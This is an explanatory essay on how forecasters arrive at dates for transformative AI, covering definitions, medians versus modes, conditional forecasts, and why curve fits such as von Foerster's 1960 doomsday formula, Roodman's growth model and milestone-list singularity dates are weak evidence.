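# How people arrive at dates for transformative AI, and what numerical coincidences are worth as evidence

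## What a date for transformative AI states

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. People who study AI disagree widely about when it will arrive, and many have named a year. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. The researcher Ege Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford who discusses both forecasts in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, gives 2038 as his own median for transformative AI. A curve drawn through the history of world population gives a specific day, 13 November 2026.

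A forecaster who names a year has usually assigned probabilities to many years and then picked one year to summarize them. That year means little unless the reader knows which event it refers to, how likely the forecaster thinks the event is by then, and what the forecaster assumes about the world in the meantime. For example, Amodei and Erdil are predicting different events, so only part of the gap of nearly twenty years between their dates reflects disagreement about AI.

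### The event

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grant maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed one. Under it, AI qualifies if it can do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition. AI also qualifies if it can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. Surveillance systems or autonomous weapons also qualify if they become the main driver of such a transition. Karnofsky conceded that neither definition strictly implies the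 other.

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser reported that most people who encountered the definition thought it meant a much smaller change than it does, like the "4th industrial revolution" that AI is often supposed to bring about. To correct them, he charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed far more after the industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death or the two world wars.

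Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work. The term describes what a system can do, whereas "transformative AI" describes what happens to the world, and either could come without the other. Karnofsky's example of transformative AI without AGI is a system that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to transform research, but lacks many other human abilities. Conversely, a company could have AGI in its data centre for years before the economy changed much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes when a capability exists, when people put it to use, and when society measurably changes. (Language models drafted most of the prose of this RAND report, and the researchers checked it.) A computer scientist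 who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right.

Surveys of AI researchers use narrower terms. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, told respondents that high-level machine intelligence arrives once machines, without human help, can do every task better than people and at lower cost. Full automation of labour arrives when the same holds for every occupation. The two sound almost identical, but the researchers' combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and in 2116 for full automation of labour. Respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption" in both cases, although Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as also requiring economic deployment, which would help to explain the gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*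 (2017), which reports an earlier survey in the same series, also put full automation of labour much later, with a 50% chance only after 122 years.

Even a single term can mean different things in different surveys. The survey that Karnofsky relied on in 2016 counted a system as high-level machine intelligence if it could match an ordinary person in most professions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked one group of respondents about *human-level* machine intelligence, which has the same initials, and set the threshold at doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. "Most professions", "more than 90% of tasks" and "every task" are different events, so a person with consistent opinions should give a different date for each.

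Forecasting platforms need an event that a stranger can check, and that event may differ from the one people care about. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has a long-running question on AGI with four conditions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the question for requiring general robotic skills, which AI could lack while doing most remote office work, and for omitting the ability to carry through long projects or to have new scientific ideas. If a prediction names no checkable event, nobody can judge it until someone defines one. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to do this for Anthropic's term "powerful AI". Under that definition, its author put the chance of the prediction coming true at around 6%.

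The terms are still useful despite their vagueness. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers planning a route from the valley can talk sensibly about being inside the cloud or above it, though none of them will be able to identify the step at which they entered it. The vagueness does the most harm near the date itself, when people start to argue about whether it has already come.

### One belief, four dates

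Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster thinks transformative AI is as likely to take more than six years as less. The wait could exceed six years by much more than it could fall short, so the forecaster uses a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of that logarithm, σ, is 1, so a change of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the wait by about 2.7. For a median of m years, the lognormal distribution peaks at m × e^(−σ²) years and has a mean of m × e^(σ²/2) years.

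| Summary | Calculation | Wait in years | Date | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 6 × e^(−1) | 2.2 | early 2029 | 16% |
| 25% point | 6 × e^(−0.674) | 3.1 | around the end of 2029 | 25% |
| Median | 6 | 6.0 | late 2032 | 50% |
| Mean | 6 × e^(0.5) | 9.9 | late 2036 | 69% |

The modal date is the most likely one, yet here the forecaster thinks there is only about one chance in six of arrival by then. The median date splits the probability in half. The mean averages over all the waits, so a few very long ones push it later, and a forecaster who gives any chance to "never" has no finite mean. The forecaster could honestly quote any of the four years, and a newspaper could present them as four opinions. The 80% interval, from the 10% point to the 90% point, runs from the summer of 2028 to the summer of 2048 and conveys the belief better than any one of those years.

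Published forecasts have this lopsided shape too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has published a distribution for the arrival date of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to Ord, it peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own interval for transformative AI is wider, from 3 to 100 years.

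Confusing a forecast's mode with its median can suggest a change of mind that nobody had. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, complained that the Washington Post had compared its old modal year, 2027, with Kokotajlo's new median. His median had moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a smaller shift than the one from 2027. The press was not wholly to blame. The group admitted that it had not reported its old medians very prominently, and in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, allowed that one could debate whether its timeline represented the median or the mode.

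The same post also distinguishes the median date from the date a model produces when every input is set to its median. The two are easy to confuse. For example, a project might have two stages, each equally likely to last 1, 2 or 9 years. The median for each stage is 2 years, so setting both stages to their medians gives a total of 4 years. But five of the nine equally likely combinations take 10 years or longer, and the median total is 10 years.

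A forecaster's median also moves later as time passes without transformative AI. If the forecaster in the table reaches early 2029 without it and has learned nothing else, the probability assigned to earlier years shifts to later ones, and the median moves from late 2032 to the spring of 2034. The original forecast already implied this shift, though critics may call it a retreat. Ord remarks that academics might hope people read a named year as a median, but most people take it as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened.

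### The conditions

Many forecasts are conditional. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" when giving dates for high-level machine intelligence, but not when giving dates for full automation of labour. Some of the gap between 2047 and 2116 may therefore come from respondents who expected a disruption, though the survey results don't show how much.

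In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government intervening to slow it. The group's earlier supplementary material had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the forecasters were in practice assuming there would be none.

A date that assumes nobody slows AI development can be much earlier than one that allows for a slowdown. Say a forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2030 if nobody slows development, a 15% chance if somebody does, and a 40% chance that somebody will. The unconditional probability is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 15%, or 36%. The end of 2030 is therefore the median date in the conditional forecast, while the unconditional median is later. If governments do slow development and 2030 ends without transformative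 AI, the conditional forecast is neither right nor wrong, because its condition was not met.

In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord says one error is forecasting what "could" happen instead of what "will". The survey terms are deliberately about "could", since they are defined by when machines would be able to do the work, while Karnofsky's rough definition is about "will", because it requires a transition to take place. To get from the first kind of date to the second, a forecaster has to add an estimate of how long people take to build, permit and adopt what has become possible.

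### Where the dates come from

People arrive at a date in three common ways. Some extend a trend by measuring how fast a quantity such as AI's usefulness to programmers is growing and calculating when it will reach a level they take to mark the event. Others ask AI researchers in a survey, or experienced forecasters on a platform, and combine the answers. Others model the compute required. Cold Takes' *Where AI forecasting stands today* describes the best-known version, which estimates what it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain to do the hardest tasks humans do, and when somebody could afford it. These methods overlap, since a compute model needs trends in prices and a survey respondent may have read the compute model. Epoch AI, a research group that compared a dozen or so forecasts, also warned that they do not all define the event in the same way, so an average of them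 calls for extra caution.

A date extrapolated from a trend depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, while in hyperbolic growth the doubling time shrinks fast enough that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. In the table, both curves start at size 1 and take ten years to double for the first time. Each later doubling on the hyperbolic curve takes half as long as the one before, so the size after t years is 20 / (20 − t).

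| Size | Exponential: year reached | Hyperbolic: year reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 15 |
| 8 | 30 | 17.5 |
| 16 | 40 | 18.75 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 19.98 |
| infinity | never | 20 |

No real quantity becomes infinite, so the formula must fail at some point before year 20. A date of this kind, such as 13 November 2026, marks the point where a curve stops making sense, and connecting that point with any event takes a further argument. The two curves are also very hard to tell apart early on, because over the first ten years they never differ by more than about 6%, which noise in the data could easily hide. By year 20, one has reached 4 while the other has grown without limit. The AI Futures Project met this problem with the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, measured in skilled-human working time. According to *Q2.5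 2026 Timelines Update*, people strongly disagree about how far that trend is superexponential, meaning faster than any fixed doubling time, and the choice can lead to vastly different predictions.

### When dates agree

Two routes that end in the same year seem to confirm each other. How much they do depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a street is wet in the morning 95% of the time when it rained overnight and 5% of the time when it didn't, because of a burst pipe or a spilled bucket. The likelihood ratio of a wet street for rain is 95 / 5 = 19. If the chance of rain was 20% beforehand, the odds were 1 to 4, and multiplying by 19 makes them 19 to 4, or about 83%. Now suppose the council hoses the street down every morning. The street would be wet whether or not it rained,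 so the ratio is 1 and the chance of rain stays at 20%.

Agreement between forecasts works in the same way. In August 2026 Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizons, the speed-up that AI gives to programmers and the revenue of AI companies, gave him basically the same date for the automated coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the automated coder as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. He called the three answers independent and took their agreement as some reason to be somewhat more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all three himself, and the group acknowledged that its members might have leaned towards their existing views without noticing, although they had mostly tried not to look at the results first. His sense of how fast AI is moving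 could have made the three methods agree even on a wrong date. The ratio is probably above 1, since the methods use different data, but probably a good deal lower than if three strangers had chosen the inputs.

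## 13 November 2026: a date from the growth of world population

Friday 13 November 2026 comes from *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a five-page article in the journal *Science* by Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, and two of his students. They drew a curve through two thousand years of estimates of the world's population and found that it reached infinity late in 2026. They did not mention AI. The curve entered AI forecasting about sixty years later, when other writers noticed that the world economy had long followed a similar curve and asked whether AI could return the economy to it.

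### The formula

If births exceed deaths by a fixed percentage every year, a population grows exponentially. In most species that percentage falls as numbers rise, because the animals compete for food, and the population levels off, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people may be different because they can communicate. People form coalitions against the hazards of nature, and a larger coalition may cope with them better, so a growing population could raise its own growth rate. They wrote this as

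a = a₀ × N^(1/k)

where N is the number of people, a is births minus deaths per person per year, and a₀ and k are constants. Since the population grows by a × N each year, its size in year t works out as

N = C / (t* − t)^k

Here C is another constant, and t* is the year in which the formula divides by zero. If k is 1, doubling the population doubles its growth rate, and each doubling takes half the time left before t*.

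To estimate the constants, they collected 24 published figures for world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that appeared to be copied from another. A least-squares fit, which picks the curve with the smallest total squared error, gave t* = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, C = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11 and k = 0.990 ± 0.009. The curve typically missed the data by about 7%, which is close given that the figures for Roman times are partly guesses.

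They also claimed that the date had become easier to predict. Charlemagne, they said, could have predicted it to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. In 1960 they put their own margin at about ten years, because they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation. But that 4% refers to calendar time, and on their curve the population doubled fewer than five times between the year 0 and 1958 and would have to double infinitely many times in the remaining 69 years.

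### What the population did

| Year | Calculation | Formula (billions) | United Nations estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1.79 × 10^11 / 66.87^0.99 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 1.79 × 10^11 / 36.87^0.99 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 1.79 × 10^11 / 26.87^0.99 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 1.79 × 10^11 / 6.87^0.99 | 27 | 7.9 |

The formula did well for three decades. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the historian Alan MacEachern as saying that the formula's accuracy began to falter only around 1993, halfway to doomsday. But the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) says in the post *1960* that the population left the curve in 1961.

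They disagree less than they seem to, because a population's growth can slow long before its size falls behind a curve. In the formula, the growth rate in any year is k / (t* − t), or 1.5% in 1960, 1.7% in 1968 and 14% in 2020. David Roodman points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) that the actual growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since fallen by half. In the 1960s the population was therefore growing faster than the formula required, and it built up a lead that lasted until the 1990s. Anyone who checked the formula against total population would have found that it still fit for about 25 years after growth had begun to slow.

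The formula left out the cause of the slowdown. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, attributes the earlier acceleration to medicine, hygiene and food production, which kept more children alive, rather than to parents having more children. Death rates cannot fall below zero, so this source of acceleration was bound to run out. After that, growth could speed up only if people had more and more children. Instead, families shrank as mortality fell, contraception spread and people moved to cities. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026). Origo reports a United Nations projection that the population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

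Biological limits on births would eventually have kept the population from following the curve, even if parents had wanted enormous families. Alexander notes that a woman can have at most one child every nine months. If half of humanity gave birth that often and nobody died, the population would still take about fifteen months to double. The formula predicts faster doubling than that from the spring of 2024 onward.

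Von Foerster and colleagues' subtitle does make the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for the previous two thousand years, and that condition failed. Their remedy was to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or just over two children per family, which they thought would take a deliberate control mechanism they called a "peoplo-stat". Birth rates have since fallen by about that much without any worldwide mechanism. As the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs, von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children.

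### Why the day carries no information

The day passed with more than 8 billion people alive. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* describes a "Doomsday Conference" that researchers held in Vienna to mark it, where many were thinking about AI. Cohen told Gibbs that the choice of day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the prediction had a stated error of five and a half years either way.

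The arithmetic supports him. Taken literally, the fitted value of 2026.87 is 317.6 days into the year, which is the afternoon of Saturday 14 November. Von Foerster and colleagues rounded to two decimal places, so the value could stand for any moment from the 12th to the 16th and does not single out Friday the 13th.

The error band is far wider. It runs from May 2021 to May 2032, about 4,000 days, of which 18 are Friday the thirteenths. Von Foerster (2003), in *Understanding Understanding*, gives his date of birth as 13 November 1911. In this century 13 November falls on a Friday at least once in any eleven-year stretch, so the band would have contained a suitable birthday wherever the fit had centred it. He and his colleagues may also have chosen the birthday before doing the fit. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, finds it unclear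 how they did such a fit in the age of the slide rule. He thinks they most likely settled on the date somewhat informally and then estimated the other two constants around it, which is much easier.

The year is also less certain than ± 5.5 years. That range measures how precisely the data determine t* if the formula is right and continues to hold. It leaves out the chance that growth would stop following the formula, as it later did, and nobody could have calculated that chance from the 24 estimates.

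It is harder to tell how serious von Foerster was. The article contains plenty of jokes. He and his students ran the formula backwards and dated the first human, a "hypothetical 'Adam'", to about 200 billion years ago, roughly eight times the age of the universe as astronomers then estimated it. They mention a proposal to send surplus people into space and regret that no re-entry permit can be given. But when critics wrote to *Science* calling the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", the reply defended the mathematics and the conclusion, as SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) recounts.

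MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, looked for an answer in von Foerster's papers. Von Foerster had trained as a magician in Austria, and he and his students had first planned for humanity to "choke" before they changed it to being squeezed to death. He also wrote a withering rebuttal to one letter before the journal told him that the letter was a joke. The papers also contain a sincere exchange with a woman in Nova Scotia, who wrote to him about pregnancies that she and others had not wanted and could not prevent. He promised to use what influence he had. MacEachern suggests, without claiming to know, that von Foerster was betting on women's freedom to choose. Most likely, he was serious about the fit and the warning, and used the Friday date to get people to read them.

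### How the curve reached AI

Alexander's essay, which he labels "very speculative" and credits largely to conversation with Paul Christiano, explains the curve differently. In his account, people invent things, inventions raise the food supply, more food supports more people, and more people invent more things, so growth keeps getting faster. He presents this as von Foerster's model, although the 1960 equations have no term for technology and rest on the looser idea of coalitions.

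The loop should speed up the economy as well as the population, and Alexander argues that it did. For thousands of years the world economy's doubling time kept shrinking, on a trend that would have made growth infinitely fast in the early twenty-first century, give or take a century or two. The doubling time stopped shrinking around 1960, in his account because people had stopped using extra wealth to have more children, so extra wealth no longer produced many more inventors. He says machines replaced some of the missing labour but couldn't invent things.

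AI might restart hyperbolic growth. If money can buy computers that do research, more output pays for more AI researchers, whose discoveries raise output again. Alexander thinks this could happen even if the AI were not much smarter than people, provided that the computing power available for research grows with the money available. He expects some other bottleneck would eventually stop it, but before then "things could get very strange".

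### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, put this kind of growth on a firmer statistical footing. He used gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In 1990 dollars it rises from $1.6 billion to about $74 trillion. The core of his model is

growth rate = s × y^B

where y is world output, s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, output reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. (The matching exponent in the 1960 formula is 1/k, or about 1.01.)

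History does not follow a smooth curve, so he added random shocks with lasting effects, just as a plague might delay an invention and everything that depended on it. He ran 10,000 simulated futures starting from output in 2019. The median year in which output reached infinity was 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. The fitted model put the chance of no explosion at about 1 in 10^69, although he had hoped that randomness would make an explosion possible rather than inevitable.

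That figure reflects the model more than the economy. Roodman notes that his range covers the randomness of history and the imprecision of the estimates, but not uncertainty about whether the model has the right structure. Von Foerster's error band also leaves out that uncertainty.

Some evidence suggests that the model's structure is wrong. Roodman repeatedly fitted the model to the data before a given year and checked where the next observation fell among the simulated ones. For a correct model, these positions should be spread evenly. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 came out above the 90th percentile, and all four observations since 1990 were low. On a smooth curve with B at 0.55 that ends in 2047, output in 2019 would have been growing by 1 / (0.55 × 28), or about 6.5% a year. Output had actually doubled since 2000, an average of about 3.7% a year. If it then grew by 3% a year until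 2026, the same curve would put the explosion in 2051 instead of 2047.

The long record is also less independent of von Foerster's than it looks. Most people before 1800 lived barely above subsistence, so estimates of early world output are largely population estimates multiplied by a subsistence income. The first figure in Roodman's series is 4 million people at $400 each. The two curves therefore share much of their evidence, and the hyperbolic growth in both should count as little more than one finding. Curves drawn through lists of historical milestones also end in this century, but they have other problems.

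Roodman does not expect infinite output. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run and could shoot up or collapse. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, a simulated explosion in output became a collapse. He also points out that inventions take time to spread, which alone is enough to keep output finite, but not to prevent a very large increase. If the old pattern continues, he thinks AI is the most plausible way for that to happen.

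### Whether a broken trend could resume

The case for expecting accelerating growth to resume doesn't depend on the fit, so it is stronger than the fate of the 1960 forecast might suggest. Economists usually get steady growth in their models by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate. Roodman shows that growth can accelerate if some output goes into improving technology, as it does in reality. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling the first three inputs doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, the economy adds four units of each input in the next generation instead of one. Each input triples from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36.

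The same theory can explain the pause. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of his, argues that the most plausible models have diminishing returns to the search for new ideas. In those models, exponential population growth is needed just to keep economic growth steady, so the lack of acceleration since 1880 is unsurprising. But growth could accelerate if more output again produced more "people". An AI system that does research would count as one of them, so a long stretch of steady growth is weak evidence against Alexander's argument.

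Roodman adds that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment. This argument is less persuasive, because there were only a few such slowdowns and they happened when greater output still led to more people. The modern slowdown came when that link failed, so the earlier recoveries are weak evidence on whether something else will replace it.

The main difficulty is that Alexander's loop needs AI to supply whatever input research is short of. If AI can write papers but still has to wait for laboratory experiments, clinical trials or new power stations, these will limit the pace of research, and growth may speed up without becoming hyperbolic. Alexander doesn't estimate in his essay how likely that is.

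Even if the loop restarts, that is no reason to keep the old date. The constants that produced 2026 reflect how quickly people had children and shared ideas, and a loop that runs on computers would have different ones. It would also begin only once AI could do the research. If that happened in 2030, growth might take off soon afterwards, and if it happened in 2080, the economy could spend another half century growing at about its present rate. The records of population and output don't indicate which is more likely, because people did all the inventing in the period they cover. Roodman's 2047 has the same weakness, because his model has no term for AI and reaches infinity whether or not anyone builds it. These curves make another acceleration of growth easier to take seriously, but any estimate of when AI could cause one has to come from other evidence.

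## 2027, 2029 and 2040: dates from lists of historical milestones

Other curves that end in this century are based on lists of major events, such as the first cells, the first mammals, farming, printing and the internet. The gaps between these events get shorter towards the present. If they kept shrinking in the same way, infinitely many milestones would occur before a certain date, which different writers have put at 2027, 2029 and 2040. Mathematicians call a point where a formula goes to infinity a singularity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and others use the word for a coming period of extremely rapid technological change.

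These dates are weaker evidence than they look, even though different lists give nearly the same year and the curves fit almost perfectly. The fit comes mostly from how people space events when they write such a list, and the year depends on the last few entries.

### From a list to a year

Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) contains a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". It plots milestones by how long ago each happened and how much time passed before the next one. The points lie close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, meaning that each step along an axis multiplies the value by ten. One version of the chart uses a list of 27 milestones by the physicist Theodore Modis, from the origin of the Milky Way 10 billion years ago to the internet and the human genome, which Modis placed five years before 2000.

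Kurzweil called the pattern exponential and did not fit a curve to it. (His own date for the Singularity, 2045, comes from trends in computing power.) The Russian social scientist Andrey Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, did fit one. He first turned each gap into a rate, a step he took from the Moscow physicist Alexander Panov. For example, Modis put the industrial revolution 225 years before 2000, and modern physics, electricity and the car 100 years before. The gap is 125 years, so the rate in 1775 was 1/125, or 0.008 milestones per year. Korotayev then used least squares to find the curve closest to all the rates:

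y = C / (t* − t)^β

Here y is the rate in year t, C and β are constants, and t* is the year in which the rate becomes infinite. The formula has the same shape as the 1960 population curve, but it describes milestones per year instead of people. He repeated the exercise for a list that Panov had compiled.

| List | C | β | t* | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis–Kurzweil | 2.054 | 1.003 | 2029 | 0.9989 |
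| Panov | 1.886 | 1.01 | 2027 | 0.9991 |

R² is the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, so a value of 1 means a perfect fit. For 1775, the first curve gives 2.054 / 254^1.003, which is again 0.008.

Since β is almost exactly 1, the rate doubles each time the remaining time halves. The curve gives about one milestone per thousand years at two thousand years before t*, and it gives about one per century at two hundred years before. Korotayev points out that this growth is hyperbolic and that Kurzweil was wrong to call it exponential.

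### Two lists without a shared source

Korotayev writes that he seriously doubted such lists when he first saw them and still has many complaints about which events Modis and Panov chose and how they dated them. He changed his mind because Modis, in Geneva, and Panov, in Moscow, had worked separately and their lists still yielded nearly the same equation, which neither of them had tried to fit.

Korotayev also compared Modis's and Panov's bibliographies and found no work in common. Modis used only English-language sources, while 27 of Panov's 30 references were Russian works or Russian translations. Korotayev says in a note that he used the earlier Russian version of Panov's work, because Panov's English version added articles from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which Modis had also used.

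The lists differ a good deal. Only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date in both. Both men mention the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main groups of animals appeared, but Modis dates it to 430 million years ago and Panov to between 590 and 510 million. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven. Modis includes the first flowering plants and the first orangutan, for example, but Panov includes neither.

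Korotayev takes the differences between Modis's and Panov's lists as a sign that the lists are independent, which would make their agreement on the curve stronger evidence. But the differences also suggest that the curve has little to do with the events. If life and society had really advanced in distinct jumps, two careful people should have found mostly the same ones. Modis and Panov found different jumps and still got the same curve, as we would expect if almost any list of this kind produces it.

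The lack of a common source also doesn't make their choices independent. Both were physicists writing in the early 2000s, and both wanted a list of manageable length that ran from the distant past to their own time. Such a list has to skip enormous stretches of early history and cover recent history in more detail.

### Why almost any such list gives a hyperbola

Suppose somebody picks milestones so that each is r times closer to t* than the one before. They are then evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. A milestone x years before t* is followed by one x/r years before t*, so

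gap = x − x/r = x × (r − 1)/r

rate = 1/gap = [r/(r − 1)] / x

The exponent of x is 1 whatever the milestones are. If r is 2, the constant is also 2 and the formula is 2/x, which is very close to what Korotayev found for Modis's list. A list of famous shipwrecks would give the same curve if its author spaced the entries this way.

The constant depends on how many milestones a person lists. Modis's milestones run from 10 billion years before 2029 to 79 years before it in 25 steps, so each is on average 2.1 times closer to 2029 than the last. If r is this ratio, the constant r/(r − 1) is 1.9. Panov took 18 steps to cover a similar span, which makes r about 2.7 and the constant 1.6. (The fitted constants are a little higher, partly because the fitted exponents are slightly above 1.) Because r/(r − 1) falls only from 2 to 1.5 as r rises from 2 to 3, lists with different spacing can give similar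 constants. Korotayev was struck by how close these two are. The constant also depends on where in each gap the rate is measured. Korotayev notes that using the middle instead of the start brings it closer to 1 than to 2.

Panov calculated a ratio of 2.67 for his own list and noticed that it was close to the mathematical constant e, about 2.718. He left open whether the match had any deep meaning, but it probably has none. *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, a later version of Korotayev's paper, describes a list by Leonid Grinin that has almost twice as many transitions since the beginning of farming and a ratio close to the square root of e. Putting twice as many steps into the same span always reduces the ratio to its square root. If Panov had left out two of his milestones, his ratio would have been about 3.

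A real list is never perfectly even, but the unevenness barely lowers R². The rates in Panov's list differ by a factor of about 60 million from first to last, so the curve can miss a particular rate by half with little effect on R². The typical miss is about a fifth on both lists, much worse than the 7% by which the 1960 curve missed the population figures. In Modis's list, flowering plants follow the first mammals and dinosaurs after 71 million years, whereas the formula gives about 108 million. R² can be 0.999 despite errors of that size because nearly all of the variation comes from the difference between geological time and modern history.

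### How the last few entries fix the year

The old milestones barely constrain t*. Moving it from 2027 to 2127 increases the time since the origin of life by 0.0000025% and the time since the beginning of farming by about 1%, but it more than doubles the time since 1950, from 77 years to 177. The slope of the line therefore comes from four billion years of history, while t* depends mostly on milestones from the twentieth century.

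Repeating Korotayev's fit on Panov's dates shows that the data only weakly favour 2027. With t* set to 2027, R² is 0.9990, which matches his figure to within rounding. R² is still 0.9990 with t* at 2015 or 2046, and it falls only to 0.9985 at 2100. A conventional 95% interval for t* runs from about 2000 to about 2075, even if the formula is exactly right and the errors are independent.

Individual gaps also give different values of t*. If β is rounded to 1, a single gap is enough to calculate t*, because the time from the start of the gap to t* is C times the gap's length.

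| List | Gap | Calculation | t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis | 1775 to 1900 | 1775 + 2.054 × 125 | 2032 |
| Modis | 1900 to 1950 | 1900 + 2.054 × 50 | 2003 |
| Modis | 1950 to 1995 | 1950 + 2.054 × 45 | 2042 |
| Panov | 1500 to 1835 | 1500 + 1.886 × 335 | 2132 |
| Panov | 1835 to 1950 | 1835 + 1.886 × 115 | 2052 |
| Panov | 1950 to 1991 | 1950 + 1.886 × 41 | 2027 |

The last 41 years of Panov's list are enough to produce 2027 by themselves. They run from what he calls the information revolution, in 1950, to the collapse of the communist bloc and the globalization of information, in 1991. These events don't have obvious dates. If he had dated the last milestone to 2001, perhaps because most people were not yet online in 1991, the same calculation would have given 1950 + 1.886 × 51, or about 2046.

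The result also depends on the method. Panov treated his dates as a series whose gaps shrink by a constant ratio and calculated that the series would end in 2004, 23 years earlier than the date Korotayev got from the same list.

The agreement between 2027 and 2029 is therefore much less surprising than it looks. Both lists have a milestone in 1950 and another in the 1990s, near the end of the history their compilers could draw on. With a constant near 2, those entries alone put t* in the second quarter of this century. Korotayev is enthusiastic about the equations, but he says in a note that he would not take the closeness of the dates too seriously and that there is "a very high degree of coincidence here".

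### Schmidhuber's halving intervals

In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber (2007) describes a simpler pattern. He counts back in human lifetimes of 80 years from a point around 2040 that he calls Omega. Each major development in his list comes half as many lifetimes before Omega as the previous one. The dates below assume that Omega is exactly 2040.

| Lifetimes before Omega | Date | Some of the developments he names |
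|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BCE | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 256 | 18,400 BCE | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BCE | Farming |
| 64 | 3100 BCE | Writing |
| 32 | 520 BCE | Greek democracy, science and philosophy |
| 16 | 760 | Printing in China |
| 8 | 1400 | Mongol Empire, guns, Renaissance, Reformation |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines, cheap electricity |
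| 1 | 1960 | Spacecraft, commercial computers, structure of DNA |
| 1/2 | 2000 | Personal computers, the Web, a mathematical theory of universal AI |
| 1/4 | 2020 | Many computers with more raw power than a brain |
| 1/8 | 2030 | Possibly AI that keeps improving itself |

He built this list with r = 2, so its rate is exactly 2/x. A fit would give a perfect R² and return 2040, the date he started from. Any evidence would have to come from how well real events match the dates.

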